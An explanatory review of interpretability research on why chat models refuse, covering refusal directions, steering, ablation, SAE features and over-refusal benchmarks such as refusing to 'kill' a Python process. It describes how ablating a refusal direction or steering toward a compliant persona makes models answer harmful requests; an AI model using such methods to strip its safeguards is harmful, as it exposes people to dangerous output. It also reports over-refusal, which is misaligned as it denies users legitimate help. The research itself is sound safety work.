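# Diagnosing why a language model refused: what interpretability tools can and cannot tell

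## Three reasons a model might refuse, and what would tell them apart

A refusal is a response in which a language model declines to do what the user asked, for whatever reason. Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama to refuse requests that could cause harm. These models also refuse some harmless requests, a fault researchers call over-refusal. A jailbreak is a prompt that causes the opposite fault, getting a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

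To fix either fault, it helps to know why the model refused a given request, because different causes probably need different corrections. The model may have mistaken a harmless request for a dangerous one, reacted to a single alarming word, or declined because the assistant character it plays declines such requests. Interpretability tools might identify the cause. They let researchers read a model's internal activity while it processes a prompt, or change that activity and observe the effect on the reply.

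### One refusal text, several causes

*XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts made by slightly editing the safe ones. One contrast is between killing a Python process, which means stopping a running program, and killing a person. If a model refused both in the same words, nobody could tell from the wording whether it had detected a danger or only the word "kill". This is a realistic case, because nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals in the study, across every type of prompt, took the form "Sorry, but I can't assist with that."

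Longer refusals give reasons, but those reasons are poor evidence of why the model refused. Ollama's *Llama 3 is not very censored*, a vendor's comparison of two Meta models, includes a request for help to "kill time at the airport". Llama 2 declined, and its reply included the phrase "I'm just an AI" and a statement that it could not encourage illegal activities or self-harm. The word "kill", the talk of harm and the stock phrase about being an AI all appear in one exchange, and any of them might be incidental to the refusal.

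The next case is more telling because the cause of the refusal is known. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, added a fixed vector to the internal activity of Google's Gemma 7B while it responded to a question about the physical benefits of yoga. The model refused, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The added vector caused this refusal, but the model's text gave an unrelated reason.

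Three causes account for most of what researchers have proposed:

- Harm recognition: the model represents the request as likely to cause harm, and that representation drives the refusal.
- Surface cue: a word, format or phrasing triggers refusal whether or not the request is harmful.
- Persona convention: declining is part of how the assistant character behaves, as in "as an AI, I can't".

A refusal counts as harm recognition if the model represents the request as harmful and refuses for that reason. A model might instead represent a request as harmful but refuse for some other reason, or refuse a request it represents as harmless. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) gives evidence that models encode harmfulness as a concept distinct from refusal. The representation doesn't have to be correct, so a refusal still counts as harm recognition if the model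 mistakenly represents the Python question as a threat to somebody's life and refuses for that reason.

Röttger and colleagues attributed the failures they saw to "lexical overfitting", in which a model relies on surface cues and follows a crude rule, such as refusing when a prompt contains "killing", regardless of the rest of the sentence. They tested models from 2023, but the sensitivity persists in later ones. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmful prompts that eight open-weight models had previously answered and appended one unrelated harm word to each, leaving the request itself unchanged. Refusal rates rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points.

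Persona convention is easiest to see when the request is harmless. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) include a category for refusals of "humanizing" requests, which treat the model as though it had a body or a human life. A model that declines to say what it had for breakfast is keeping to its persona. Some of these refusals also state a fact about what the system cannot do, so the category has no sharp boundary.

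A refusal can have more than one of these causes. Several may be enough together when none would be enough alone. One may also lead to another. For example, the word "kill" might raise the model's estimate of how harmful a request is, and that higher estimate might then produce the refusal. The hardest case to diagnose is when two causes are present and either would be enough by itself.

### Reading and altering a model's activity

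A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chat software wraps the user's message in a chat template, which marks where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. A system prompt, a block of instructions that often describes the character the model should play, may come first. The template tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply are called post-instruction tokens. Many experiments focus on these tokens because the model has the whole request by then but has not started its answer. Zhao and colleagues also observed that deleting these tokens makes chat models refuse harmful instructions much less often, which suggests that some refusals form at these positions.

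The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately. Each step adds its output to the token's vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

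A direction is a fixed vector in this space of activations. If researchers know what a direction stands for, they can measure how strongly the model represents that thing by how far an activation extends along the direction. They usually find a direction by running the model on two groups of prompts, averaging the activations within each group, and subtracting one average from the other.

Two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Say that activations for harmful prompts average (6, 2) and those for harmless prompts average (2, 2). The difference is (4, 0), and scaling it to length one gives the direction r = (1, 0). An activation x = (5, 3) then extends 5 units along r. Researchers can intervene on it in two ways:

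- Steering adds the direction while the model runs: x′ = x + αr, where α sets the strength. With α = 2, the activation becomes (7, 3).
- Ablation removes it: x′ = x − (x · r)r. The activation becomes (0, 3), and later steps receive nothing along r.

Researchers compare two directions by their cosine, which is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Adding a vector perpendicular to r doesn't change the activation's component along r at that layer, though later layers may change it.

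A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a model's activations. It typically computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a cut-off. Training on activations labelled "harmful" or "harmless" finds weights that separate the two groups.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features chosen from a much longer list. Each feature has its own direction, and people can often name what activates it, such as requests about illicit goods. To ablate a feature, a researcher sets its value to zero and rebuilds the activation without it. The names should be treated with some caution because different sets of features can rebuild the same activations about equally well.

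### Four pools of prompts

Most experiments on refusal sort prompts by two facts: whether the request is harmful, and whether the unaltered model refuses it. Joad and colleagues use these labels for the result:

| | Model refuses | Model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | harmful-refused (HR) | harmful-complied (HC) |
| Benign request | benign-refused (BR) | benign-complied (BC) |

The comparison between HR and BC, the two pools in which the model behaves as its developers intended, is the least informative for diagnosis because harm, alarming vocabulary and refusal all change together. A direction computed from these pools could represent any of the three.

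The mistakes are more useful. BR, which would include a refused question about a Python process, has refusal without harm, and HC has harm without refusal. If activations along a direction are high for HR and HC but low for BR and BC, the direction tracks harm. If they are high for HR and BR instead, it tracks refusal or something correlated with refusal, such as alarming words, which are probably more common in the benign prompts a model refuses than in those it answers. The pools can therefore separate harm from refusal, but researchers need prompts matched for the purpose to separate wording from refusal.

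HC can also be hard to fill, because unaltered chat models refuse nearly all of the harmful instructions in Arditi and colleagues' test. Researchers must also decide what counts as harmful. Joad and colleagues include in their "harmful" pools any prompt the model ought to decline, including incomplete questions and requests for abilities the model lacks. For their main tests, they draw 50 prompts from each pool, so an unaltered model scores 50% for accuracy by construction.

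### What a diagnosis must show

To attribute a refusal to a particular cause, a researcher has to show that the cause was present, that changing it changes the refusal, that changing the other possible causes does not, and that the finding holds on new prompts.

Presence is the easiest of these to establish and to overinterpret. If a probe can tell harmful from harmless requests using a layer's activations, those activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. An earlier layer might encode a different property, such as whether the request contains violent words, that affects both the probed activations and the refusal. The probe would then predict refusals well even though they don't depend on the information it reads.

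Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as their worked example of how claims can go beyond the evidence. They distinguish three kinds of question. A correlation between a layer's activations and refusals supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. An intervention that changes the refusal rate supports a claim about intervening at that place under the test conditions. It doesn't establish whether this is the only mechanism, or whether the result would extend to unfamiliar jailbreaks. A counterfactual question is whether the reply to a particular prompt would have been different if a particular activation had been different. The answer holds for that run of the model, and applying it to other prompts requires further assumptions about how the model works.

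An explanation of why a model refused a particular request is a counterfactual claim, which is among the hardest kinds to support. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their methods allowed. They attribute this more to unsettled terminology than to bad findings. That seems fair, but a reader who wants to know why a model refused still has to check whether the method supports the claim.

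Steering, ablation and edited prompts are ways to change the candidate cause, but no intervention changes only that cause. For example, a steering vector meant to add "harm" may also add "violent wording". Experimenters therefore need to test rival causes separately and include control changes that should have no effect. Zhang and colleagues give a good example. In benign prompts that their eight models refused, they replaced one influential word with a synonym that had no association with harm, and refusal fell by 3 to 28 percentage points. Replacing an uninfluential word in the same way changed refusal by at most 2 points. Without that comparison, the drop might only mean that any rewording affects refusal.

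Röttger and colleagues noticed that minimal changes to a prompt could switch a model from refusing to complying, or the reverse, so a changed response to a single edited prompt is weak evidence for any particular cause. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, recommends checking an explanation on held-out data that differs in controlled ways from the data that suggested it. For refusals, that would mean testing prompts with different wording, topics and kinds of harm.

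### A toy refusal with three inputs

A small invented model illustrates these requirements. Its refusal score is the sum of three inputs, one each for harm, cue and persona, and it refuses whenever the score reaches 10. The prompt is harmful, contains an alarming word, and goes to the model in its ordinary assistant character. Each row of the table is a different version of the model, and all of them refuse this prompt.

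| What drives the refusal | Harm + cue + persona | Harm removed, cue kept | Cue removed, harm kept | Persona changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm recognition | 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 | 2, complies | 11, refuses | 11, refuses |
| Surface cue | 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 | 11, refuses | 2, complies | 11, refuses |
| Persona convention | 1 + 1 + 10 = 12 | 11, refuses | 11, refuses | 2, complies |
| All three in combination | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 8, complies | 8, complies | 8, complies |
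| Harm or cue, each sufficient | 11 + 11 + 0 = 22 | 11, refuses | 11, refuses | 22, refuses |

Asking about a Python process instead of a person removes the harm but keeps the cue. Putting the dangerous request in bland words does the reverse. Changing the persona gives the model a different character to play and leaves the user's message unchanged.

When a single cause dominates, the three tests identify it. The harm recognition row also shows why detecting a property in a model doesn't establish that the model uses it. A harm probe might also give a strong reading in the cue-driven model, because that model could represent the harm strongly even if the harm adds only one point to the refusal score.

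In the bottom row, harm and cue each supply 11 points, and either is enough to cause refusal, so removing only one doesn't stop the refusal. A researcher who ran only those two tests might conclude that neither harm nor wording mattered. The persona-driven model also refuses in both tests. Removing harm and cue together distinguishes the two models. The score drops to 0 in the model with two sufficient causes, which then complies, and to 10 in the persona-driven model, which still refuses.

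Philosophers call this overdetermination, and Mueller argues that methods relying on removal systematically miss such causes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) make a similar point in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another. When two components work like an OR gate, spoiling one has no effect because the other is enough to produce the output. Restoring one in a run where both are spoiled does reveal its effect. In the toy model, adding 11 points of harm to a score of zero is enough for a refusal, and so is adding 11 points of cue. In the combined case, adding one input to zero gives only 4 points and reveals nothing, while removal reveals all three inputs. A careful diagnosis therefore needs both kinds of test. In real networks, some components also stay inactive until others fail. Heimersheim and Nanda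 cite a study in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, which would make an important component look minor.

A real model's refusal can have two causes, each sufficient on its own. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, that independently varied whether prompts were harmful and whether they used alarming words, with 120 prompts for each of the four combinations. The model refused every harmful prompt without alarming words and 59% of the benign prompts with them. Harm had the larger influence overall, but alarming words alone were often enough, so when a prompt had both, the model could easily have still refused it if either had been removed.

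The simple sum leaves out the case where one input affects another. Suppose that in the Python question the cue word "kill" adds 2 points directly and another 9 by making the request look harmful, and that persona adds 1, for a score of 12. Deleting the word lowers the score to 1, and ablating only the harm representation lowers it to 3. Either change stops the refusal, so both the word and the harm representation pass the test of intervention. But the word is the cause, and the harm representation is a mediator, a step through which the word has most of its effect. Changing the word therefore changes the harm representation, but not the reverse.

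A harm probe helps distinguish this route from a direct one. In the Qwen experiment, the probe's average score was 0.98 on harmful prompts without trigger words, but only 0.23 on benign prompts with frightening ones. The frightening words seem to have mostly triggered refusal without first causing the model to represent the request as harmful. This is an inference from averages in one modest-sized model, and other models may well differ.

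Also, if A causes B and B causes C, it does not always follow that A causes C. Suppose a harmful prompt has a harm input of 14, with 11 from its content and 3 from an alarming word. The word affects the harm input, and the refusal depends on the harm input, but the model would still refuse without the word because the remaining 11 points are enough. Mueller illustrates the fallacy with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but it would be odd to say that the boulder saved the hiker. So finding that a cue feeds a harm feature, and that the feature feeds refusal, does not prove that the cue mattered to a particular refusal.

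Persona may act as a gate that scales the other inputs, rather than as an added input. Suppose harm contributes 10 points and the cue 2, and the total is multiplied by 1 under the ordinary assistant character and by one half under a more compliant one. Changing the character lowers the score from 12 to 6 and the model complies, even though harm recognition supplied most of the score. So compliance after a change of persona does not establish persona convention. One also has to remove the harm and see whether the refusal persists. In the gated model the score falls to 2 and the refusal disappears, whereas in the persona-driven row it persists. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) favours the gate. Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards a compliant persona cut its refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%, but only 42% of the replies were real compliance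 and 56% were degenerate text.

The distinction between cause and mediator matters most for the refusal direction, the direction whose addition induces refusal and whose removal suppresses it. Its counterpart in the toy model is the total score. If the total is set to zero, the model complies in every row of the table, and if 10 points are added to a question about yoga, it refuses. Neither result depends on which input supplied the points. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the post that preceded their paper, Arditi and colleagues made no claim about what the direction represents and allowed that it might stand for "harm", "danger" or nothing a person could interpret. Later measurements suggest that, in some models at least, it represents something other than harm. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in one multilingual model harm becomes readable in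 the middle layers, while the activity that accompanies refusal grows largest in the late ones, and that the two are nearly at right angles, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer.

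## Experiments that add or remove a refusal direction

In the toy model, the refusal direction represented the total score, not any one input. The way researchers find refusal directions in real models suggests why. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues looked for a single direction that would switch refusal on and off, and they found one in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In most later work on the internal causes of refusal, researchers build on this method or dispute it.

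### How Arditi and colleagues chose the direction

The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, then subtracted the average activation on the harmless instructions (ν) from the average on the harmful ones (μ) to get a vector, r = μ − ν. This method, called difference-in-means, produces one candidate vector for every combination of layer and post-instruction token, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens has 160 candidates.

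To choose among them, Arditi and colleagues tested each candidate on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. They measured the odds that the reply would begin with a token that usually opens a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They kept the candidate whose removal left these odds lowest on harmful prompts, out of those that met three conditions. Adding the direction had to make a refusal opening more likely than not, on average, for harmless prompts. Removing it had to leave the model's predictions for harmless prompts almost unchanged. It also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction from the last few layers might only block the word "I".

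They then steered with the chosen direction and ablated it, in both cases at every token. To steer, they added r at its full length, only at the layer it came from. Since ν + r = μ, this moves the average harmless activation exactly to the average harmful one, so the shift includes any average difference between the two sets, whether or not it relates to refusal. They ablated the direction at every layer, which stops later layers from writing it back.

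Removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer of the 100 harmful test instructions, and a separate safety classifier judged many of the new answers unsafe. The models also refused harmless instructions when the researchers added the direction. The authors concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

This is good evidence that the direction mediates refusal, but the way it was selected makes it poor evidence about what causes refusal. Candidates were selected for how well they control whether the model refuses. If harm and alarming words both feed a common signal, a direction for that signal will control refusal better than a direction for either input, so it will be selected. The validation prompts couldn't correct for this because they excluded harmful prompts the model was likely to answer and harmless ones it was likely to refuse. That left only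 the HR and BC pools, the least informative pair for diagnosis.

The Gemma model's warning about the dangers of yoga has two possible explanations. The added vector may have contained a representation of harm, in which case the model falsely represented yoga as dangerous and its reply reflected that. Or the vector may only have forced the model to begin a refusal, which it then completed with the kind of reason that usually follows. The experiment can't show which explanation is correct, although Zhao and colleagues found a separate harmfulness direction, which suggests that the difference is real.

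### Many directions with the same effect

A model may have more than one direction that controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for such directions instead of computing them by averaging. They started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step until removing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it changed answers to harmless requests as little as possible.

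The new vectors controlled refusal about as well as the difference-in-means direction, or better, and had fewer side effects. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, removing the difference-in-means direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the new vector lowered it only to 56.7. The difference-in-means direction therefore probably encodes something besides refusal.

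They also searched for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A two-dimensional cone contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂, with λ₁ and λ₂ not negative and not both zero,

where b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular vectors of length one. If b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), then (0.6, 0.8) lies in the cone and (0.6, −0.8) does not. The authors sampled 256 directions from each cone and found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. In small models, the weakest directions in the larger cones had little effect.

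Five perpendicular directions may not be five separate mechanisms, because removing one can change another in later layers. For example, removing the first component of the activation (3, 4) leaves (0, 4), with the second component unchanged. But if the next layer adds half of the first component to the second, the second component stays at 4 instead of rising to 5.5. Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interference in Gemma 2 2B, where removing either the difference-in-means direction or a refusal direction perpendicular to it weakened the other in later layers.

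They therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that approximately met this standard and still controlled refusal, although each new one had less effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four of them together led the model to answer more harmful requests than removing the difference-in-means direction did.

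This shows there is more than one way to interrupt a refusal. It doesn't show that one way corresponds to harm recognition and another to persona convention, because nothing in the procedure connects a direction to a reason for refusing. The authors also trained every direction towards the same target replies, generated with the difference-in-means direction, and they acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

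### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues took 11 kinds of request, which models decline for visibly different reasons, from four benchmarks and computed a direction for each kind in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Seven kinds involve safety or policy, including crime, hate speech and professional advice the model isn't qualified to give. In the other four, the model lacks an ability or the request lacks an answer: "humanizing" questions, unsupported tasks such as transcribing audio, incomplete requests and indeterminate ones. Each direction is the difference between the model's activations on 32 prompts of one kind that it declined and on 32 benign prompts that it answered.

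The paper calls the XSTest direction "over-refusal", which could be misleading because its appendix describes a contrast between XSTest's unsafe and safe prompts. The direction therefore belongs with the safety kinds, and the table below names it accordingly.

The directions differ between kinds, with cosines on Gemma typically 0.4 to 0.6. The closest pair, crime and hate speech, reaches 0.92, and the XSTest and incomplete-request directions are almost perpendicular at −0.06. Directions from repeated samples of the same kind have average cosines of at least 0.97, so sampling noise doesn't explain the spread. Topic doesn't easily explain it either, since every kind covers many subjects.

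Steering makes the differences between directions hard to see. At high strength, Gemma refused 92 to 100% of harmful prompts and 93 to 100% of benign ones, whichever direction the authors added. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly, except with the incomplete-request direction. With that direction, Llama refused only 65% of harmful prompts and 70% of benign ones, and Qwen refused 50% and 47%, about the same as without steering.

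The near-identical rates are partly a ceiling effect, because at high strength almost every direction makes Gemma refuse almost everything. The table gives Gemma's results for all 11 kinds, with refusal of benign prompts measured at strength 30 instead of 100. A language model sorted the stated reasons, which come from 25 harmful prompts per direction.

| Kind of request | Cosine with general-safety direction | Benign prompts refused at strength 30 | Most common stated reason | Refusals stopped by removal |
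|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety (WildGuardMix) | 1.00 | 59% | Safety, 100% | 1.8% |
| Crime | 0.73 | 66% | Safety, 88% | 14.1% |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 65% | Safety, 72% | 0.4% |
| Safety concerns (CoCoNot) | 0.66 | 56% | Safety, 56% | 0.4% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.65 | 60% | Safety, 100% | 1.3% |
| XSTest unsafe prompts | 0.63 | 65% | Safety, 60% | 4.0% |
| Unqualified advice | 0.51 | 82% | Safety, 100% | 0.0% |
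| Indeterminate | 0.31 | 40% | Lack of ability, 92% | 1.3% |
| Unsupported | 0.30 | 38% | Lack of ability, 100% | 3.1% |
| Humanizing | 0.23 | 38% | Lack of ability, 100% | 0.4% |
| Incomplete | 0.13 | 38% | Unclear request, 76% | 0.0% |

Gemma refuses 56 to 82% of benign prompts when steered at strength 30 with the safety and policy directions, and 38 to 40% with the other four. The unsteered rate is 50% by construction, so the other four fall below the baseline, and comparing the directions with each other is more useful than comparing them with no steering. Joad and colleagues say that the curves remain distinguishable at moderate strength and converge only as the strength rises.

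### Reasons that come from the vector

The fourth column of the table is the most relevant to diagnosis. It covers only harmful prompts that Gemma already refused, yet the reason Gemma gave changed with the added direction. When Joad and colleagues asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the humanizing direction replied that it was an AI and could not steal, while one steered along the incomplete-request direction said it did not understand the question.

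The effect is weaker in the other models. The humanizing direction produced safety reasons more often than any other, in 48% of refusals on Llama and 64% on Qwen. A harmful prompt probably makes the model more likely to cite safety whichever direction one adds. Gemma may also have been steered more strongly relative to its own activity.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, ran a complementary test on Gemma-2-9B using ten questions about the model itself, such as requests to reveal its system prompt. Gemma normally declines these questions or deflects them by describing itself as a language model. When they added a direction computed from harmful and neutral prompts, Gemma still declined more than 80% of the time, but words about danger, harm and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Adding random vectors of the same size gave rates of 1.13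 to 2.16. In one reply, the steered model refused to reveal its safety guidelines because the information "could be used to harm others".

The reverse experiment had much less effect. Adding the self-reference direction to harmful prompts raised the frequency of phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens.

They also made the model refuse ordinary questions by setting groups of SAE features to the values they usually have on harmful prompts. When asked how to learn Spanish, the model declined and called learning a language "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". When they set features associated with self-reference, the model answered the same kind of question by saying that, as a language model, it couldn't personally learn anything. The two interventions caused refusal on only 16% and 14% of 50 benign questions, but setting random features never caused it in 150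 trials.

So a stated reason can be false about the request and still reflect something in the model's activations. The Spanish question contained no danger, but the researchers had amplified features that normally accompany dangerous requests, and the model's explanation matched those features. This makes refusal text somewhat better evidence than the yoga example alone suggests. The text might indicate which features were active, at least in Gemma, but it can't show whether a real danger, an alarming word or a researcher's intervention activated them.

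### Shared and specialised features

Joad and colleagues used SAEs to study why refusal directions at different angles have such similar steering effects. For each kind of refusal, they ranked SAE features by how much more often each was active on prompts the model declined than on benign prompts it answered. They then averaged the directions of the top ten features to get a steering vector. Steering with this vector raised refusal of harmful and benign prompts together on Gemma and, less cleanly, on Llama.

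They then compared the top 1,000 features for each kind, out of 16,384, and found that 893 were on all 11 lists at Gemma's layer 20. They describe these as a shared core of refusal features. Other features are more specialised and respond to, for example, requests to transcribe audio or write targeted abuse. On this account, each refusal direction is a different mixture of mostly shared features.

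The account is plausible, but the count of 893 is weak evidence for it. Khindkar and Povarova report that an SAE of the same family, layer and size has only about 91 features active at a time. With about 32 prompts in each group, many of the 1,000 listed features probably barely distinguish the groups, if at all, and such features could overlap for unrelated reasons. Overlap among the top ten or fifty features would be stronger evidence.

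The feature names also need careful interpretation. A language model labelled one feature as being about harmful public communications when it was given examples from all the benchmarks, but about unsupported kinds of media when it was given only examples from CoCoNot, the benchmark that includes requests for such media. Either the feature has a broader meaning that covers both, or the labels mainly describe the examples.

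### A puzzle in the removal results

The last column of the table shows that removing the direction for any one kind stopped only 0 to 14% of refusals across a pooled set of requests that Gemma normally refuses. Joad and colleagues report that removing a direction built by sampling from all 11 kinds in turn stopped 81%. They take the contrast as evidence that the kinds share a component that no single kind's direction captures well.

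Another result in the same paper seems to conflict with this. Removing "the safety-derived direction" from Gemma eliminated refusals of requests about crime, hate speech and inappropriate topics, but left 34 to 45% of refusals in the four non-safety kinds. This direction can't be the general-safety direction in the table, because removing that one stopped only 2.5% of safety and policy refusals.

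The paper doesn't identify the direction, but its appendix contains a good candidate called Curated-32. It comes from 32 harmful and 32 benign WildGuardMix prompts, selected using the benchmark's own labels for whether a response was a refusal. On Gemma, Curated-32 stopped 95.7% of safety and policy refusals and 25% of the others. The match isn't exact, since the unnamed direction stopped 55 to 66% of non-safety refusals, though on different prompts. If Curated-32 is the unnamed direction, the two statements are compatible, because they concern different "safety" directions.

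The 81% figure has a similar problem. In the detailed results, it comes from the best of five runs of a recipe other than sampling from the kinds in turn. This recipe selected short questions that the model refused crisply. It also drew on all the kinds and stopped an average of 79% of Gemma's refusals, so a mixed direction does work on Gemma. Sampling in turn averaged 46% or 43%, depending on the number of prompts. On Qwen, the corresponding figure of 87% is for Curated-32, which comes from a single benchmark, while sampling in turn averaged 35% or 27%.

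Mixing the kinds therefore doesn't explain what makes a direction effective. Curated-32 and the general-safety direction come from the same benchmark and the same number of prompts, but removing one stopped 76% of Gemma's refusals and removing the other stopped 2%. The choice of prompts matters a great deal, but the paper doesn't isolate which aspect of that choice is responsible.

The low figures also do not show that each kind of refusal has its own mechanism. If hate-speech refusals depended on a hate-speech direction, removing that direction should have stopped at least those refusals. But removing it stopped fewer than 1% of all safety and policy refusals, a group that includes hate-speech refusals.

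Simple geometry may account for part of the gap between adding and removing. Suppose that refusal depends on a shared signal of size s along a direction r, and that a researcher intervenes on a different direction d, whose cosine with r is c. Then:

- Adding d with strength α raises the shared signal by αc.
- Removing d lowers the shared signal from s to s(1 − c²).

Suppose c is 0.5 and the model refuses whenever the signal reaches 20. Adding d at strength 100 raises the signal by 50, more than enough for a refusal. If the signal starts at 40, removing d leaves 30, and the model still refuses. With c = 0.9, removal would leave 7.6, and the model would comply. So a rough approximation to the shared direction is good enough to cause refusals when added, but not to prevent them when removed.

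The same arithmetic fits the results at lower strength. At strength 30, a direction with c = 0.5 adds 15 and falls short of the threshold, while one with c = 0.75 adds 22.5 and passes it. This calculation is only a partial explanation because it describes one layer, whereas Joad and colleagues removed directions at every layer. But it shows that adding different directions could have similar effects, and removing them could fail in similar ways, even if every refusal depended on one signal.

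### Why removing a shared signal identifies no cause

If harm recognition, surface cues and persona convention all write to one signal, removing it stops the refusal whichever of them supplied it, as in the toy model. Bayes' rule makes the consequence for diagnosis exact. The odds between two causes after a test equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of how probable the result was under each:

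odds after = odds before × P(refusal stops | harm recognition) / P(refusal stops | surface cue)

If removing the refusal direction stops every refusal, the probability that it stops a particular one is 1 whether the model recognized harm or reacted to a surface cue. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and someone who thought harm recognition twice as likely as a surface cue before the experiment should still think so afterward. Adding the direction to a harmless prompt doesn't help distinguish the two explanations either.

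How far this applies to real models depends on how much of the signal is shared, and two recent studies with matched prompts suggest that much of it is. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built pairs of prompts from common templates for three reasons to withhold an answer: ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm. For missing knowledge, for example, they replaced a real novel with an invented one. Steering Qwen3-4B along the direction for one reason also changed how often the model withheld answers for the other reasons. Directions from the matched pairs had larger effects than directions from unrelated datasets, which suggests that irrelevant differences between unmatched prompts had diluted the earlier directions.

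Their harm pairs are less tightly controlled. One pair uses the same sentence frame for picking a lock and drafting a meal plan, so the vocabulary changes along with the harm.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) used sets of four matched prompts: a question the model can't answer, a similar question it shouldn't answer, and a harmless, answerable control for each. They kept 213 sets in which all six of their models refused the first two questions and answered both controls. They subtracted the activations for each control from those for its counterpart to get one direction for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79.

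The authors also report that each direction's component along a common axis has a length of 0.92 to 0.95. This adds no evidence beyond the cosine between the two directions. They define the axis as the one halfway between the directions, so the length is always √((1 + cosine)/2), which is 0.71 even for perpendicular directions.

Other results are evidence against a single bottleneck for every refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found independent directions, and removing the unnamed safety direction left more than a third of Gemma's non-safety refusals in place. Khindkar and Povarova also found that removal can be selective. Removing 250 SAE features associated with harmful prompts cut refusals of those prompts from 100% to 55% but didn't change refusals of questions about the system prompt. Removing 250 features associated with self-reference cut refusals of system-prompt questions from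 100% to 35%, and refusals of harmful prompts only to 95%.

They favour two separate circuits as the explanation, but two detectors that feed a common signal would produce the same pattern, because disabling one would still let the other trigger refusal. The effect is also smaller than it looks. When a second judge distinguished formal refusals from deflections, removing the self-reference features mostly turned formal refusals into deflections, and only 10% of replies were neither. The experiment had 10 to 20 prompts in each group, too few to show which explanation is right.

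Refusals most likely share part of a signal, which is strong for safety and policy refusals and weaker for requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. If so, removing the signal gives some information about why the model refused. On Gemma, removing Curated-32 left 4.3% of safety and policy refusals in place, compared with 75% of other refusals. If a refusal survives this removal, the odds that it belongs to the non-safety group rise by a factor of about 17 (75 divided by 4.3).

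But a diagnosis seldom has to answer that question, because anyone can tell a request to transcribe audio from a request to plan a crime by reading it. When a model refuses a question about killing a Python process, the plausible explanations are that it judged the request harmful or that it reacted to a surface cue. None of these studies reports separately how often removing the direction stops each kind of refusal. If both causes contribute to the safety signal, removing it would stop the refusal either way.

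### What the differences between directions reveal

The argument so far is about the size of the shared signal. The directions also differ in angle, and those differences might contain some information about why the model refused.

Refusal directions carry information about the reason a model gives for refusing. Joad and colleagues tested this by rewriting the prompts used to compute a direction so that the topic stayed the same but the natural reason to refuse changed. They then recomputed the direction and used it to steer Gemma on 50 harmful prompts. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, the number of replies citing a lack of ability rose from 6 to 26. For example, when asked about procedures for human taxidermy, the steered model replied that an AI can't perform actions in the real world.

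Other rewrites had smaller effects. Turning three kinds of non-safety prompt into safety prompts raised safety reasons from 26 to between 30 and 33. Turning safety prompts into unclear requests, or into requests for unsupported media, had no measurable effect. The authors conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing rather than the topic. Their strongest case fits this conclusion, but the overall evidence is modest.

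Son and colleagues found that the part of the network's activity specific to knowledge refusals stayed near zero through most layers and separated from safety refusals only in the last few. Adding the knowledge-specific part during a reply made the model write more about uncertainty, and adding the safety-specific part made it write more about safety. They call this "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and later settles on the grounds.

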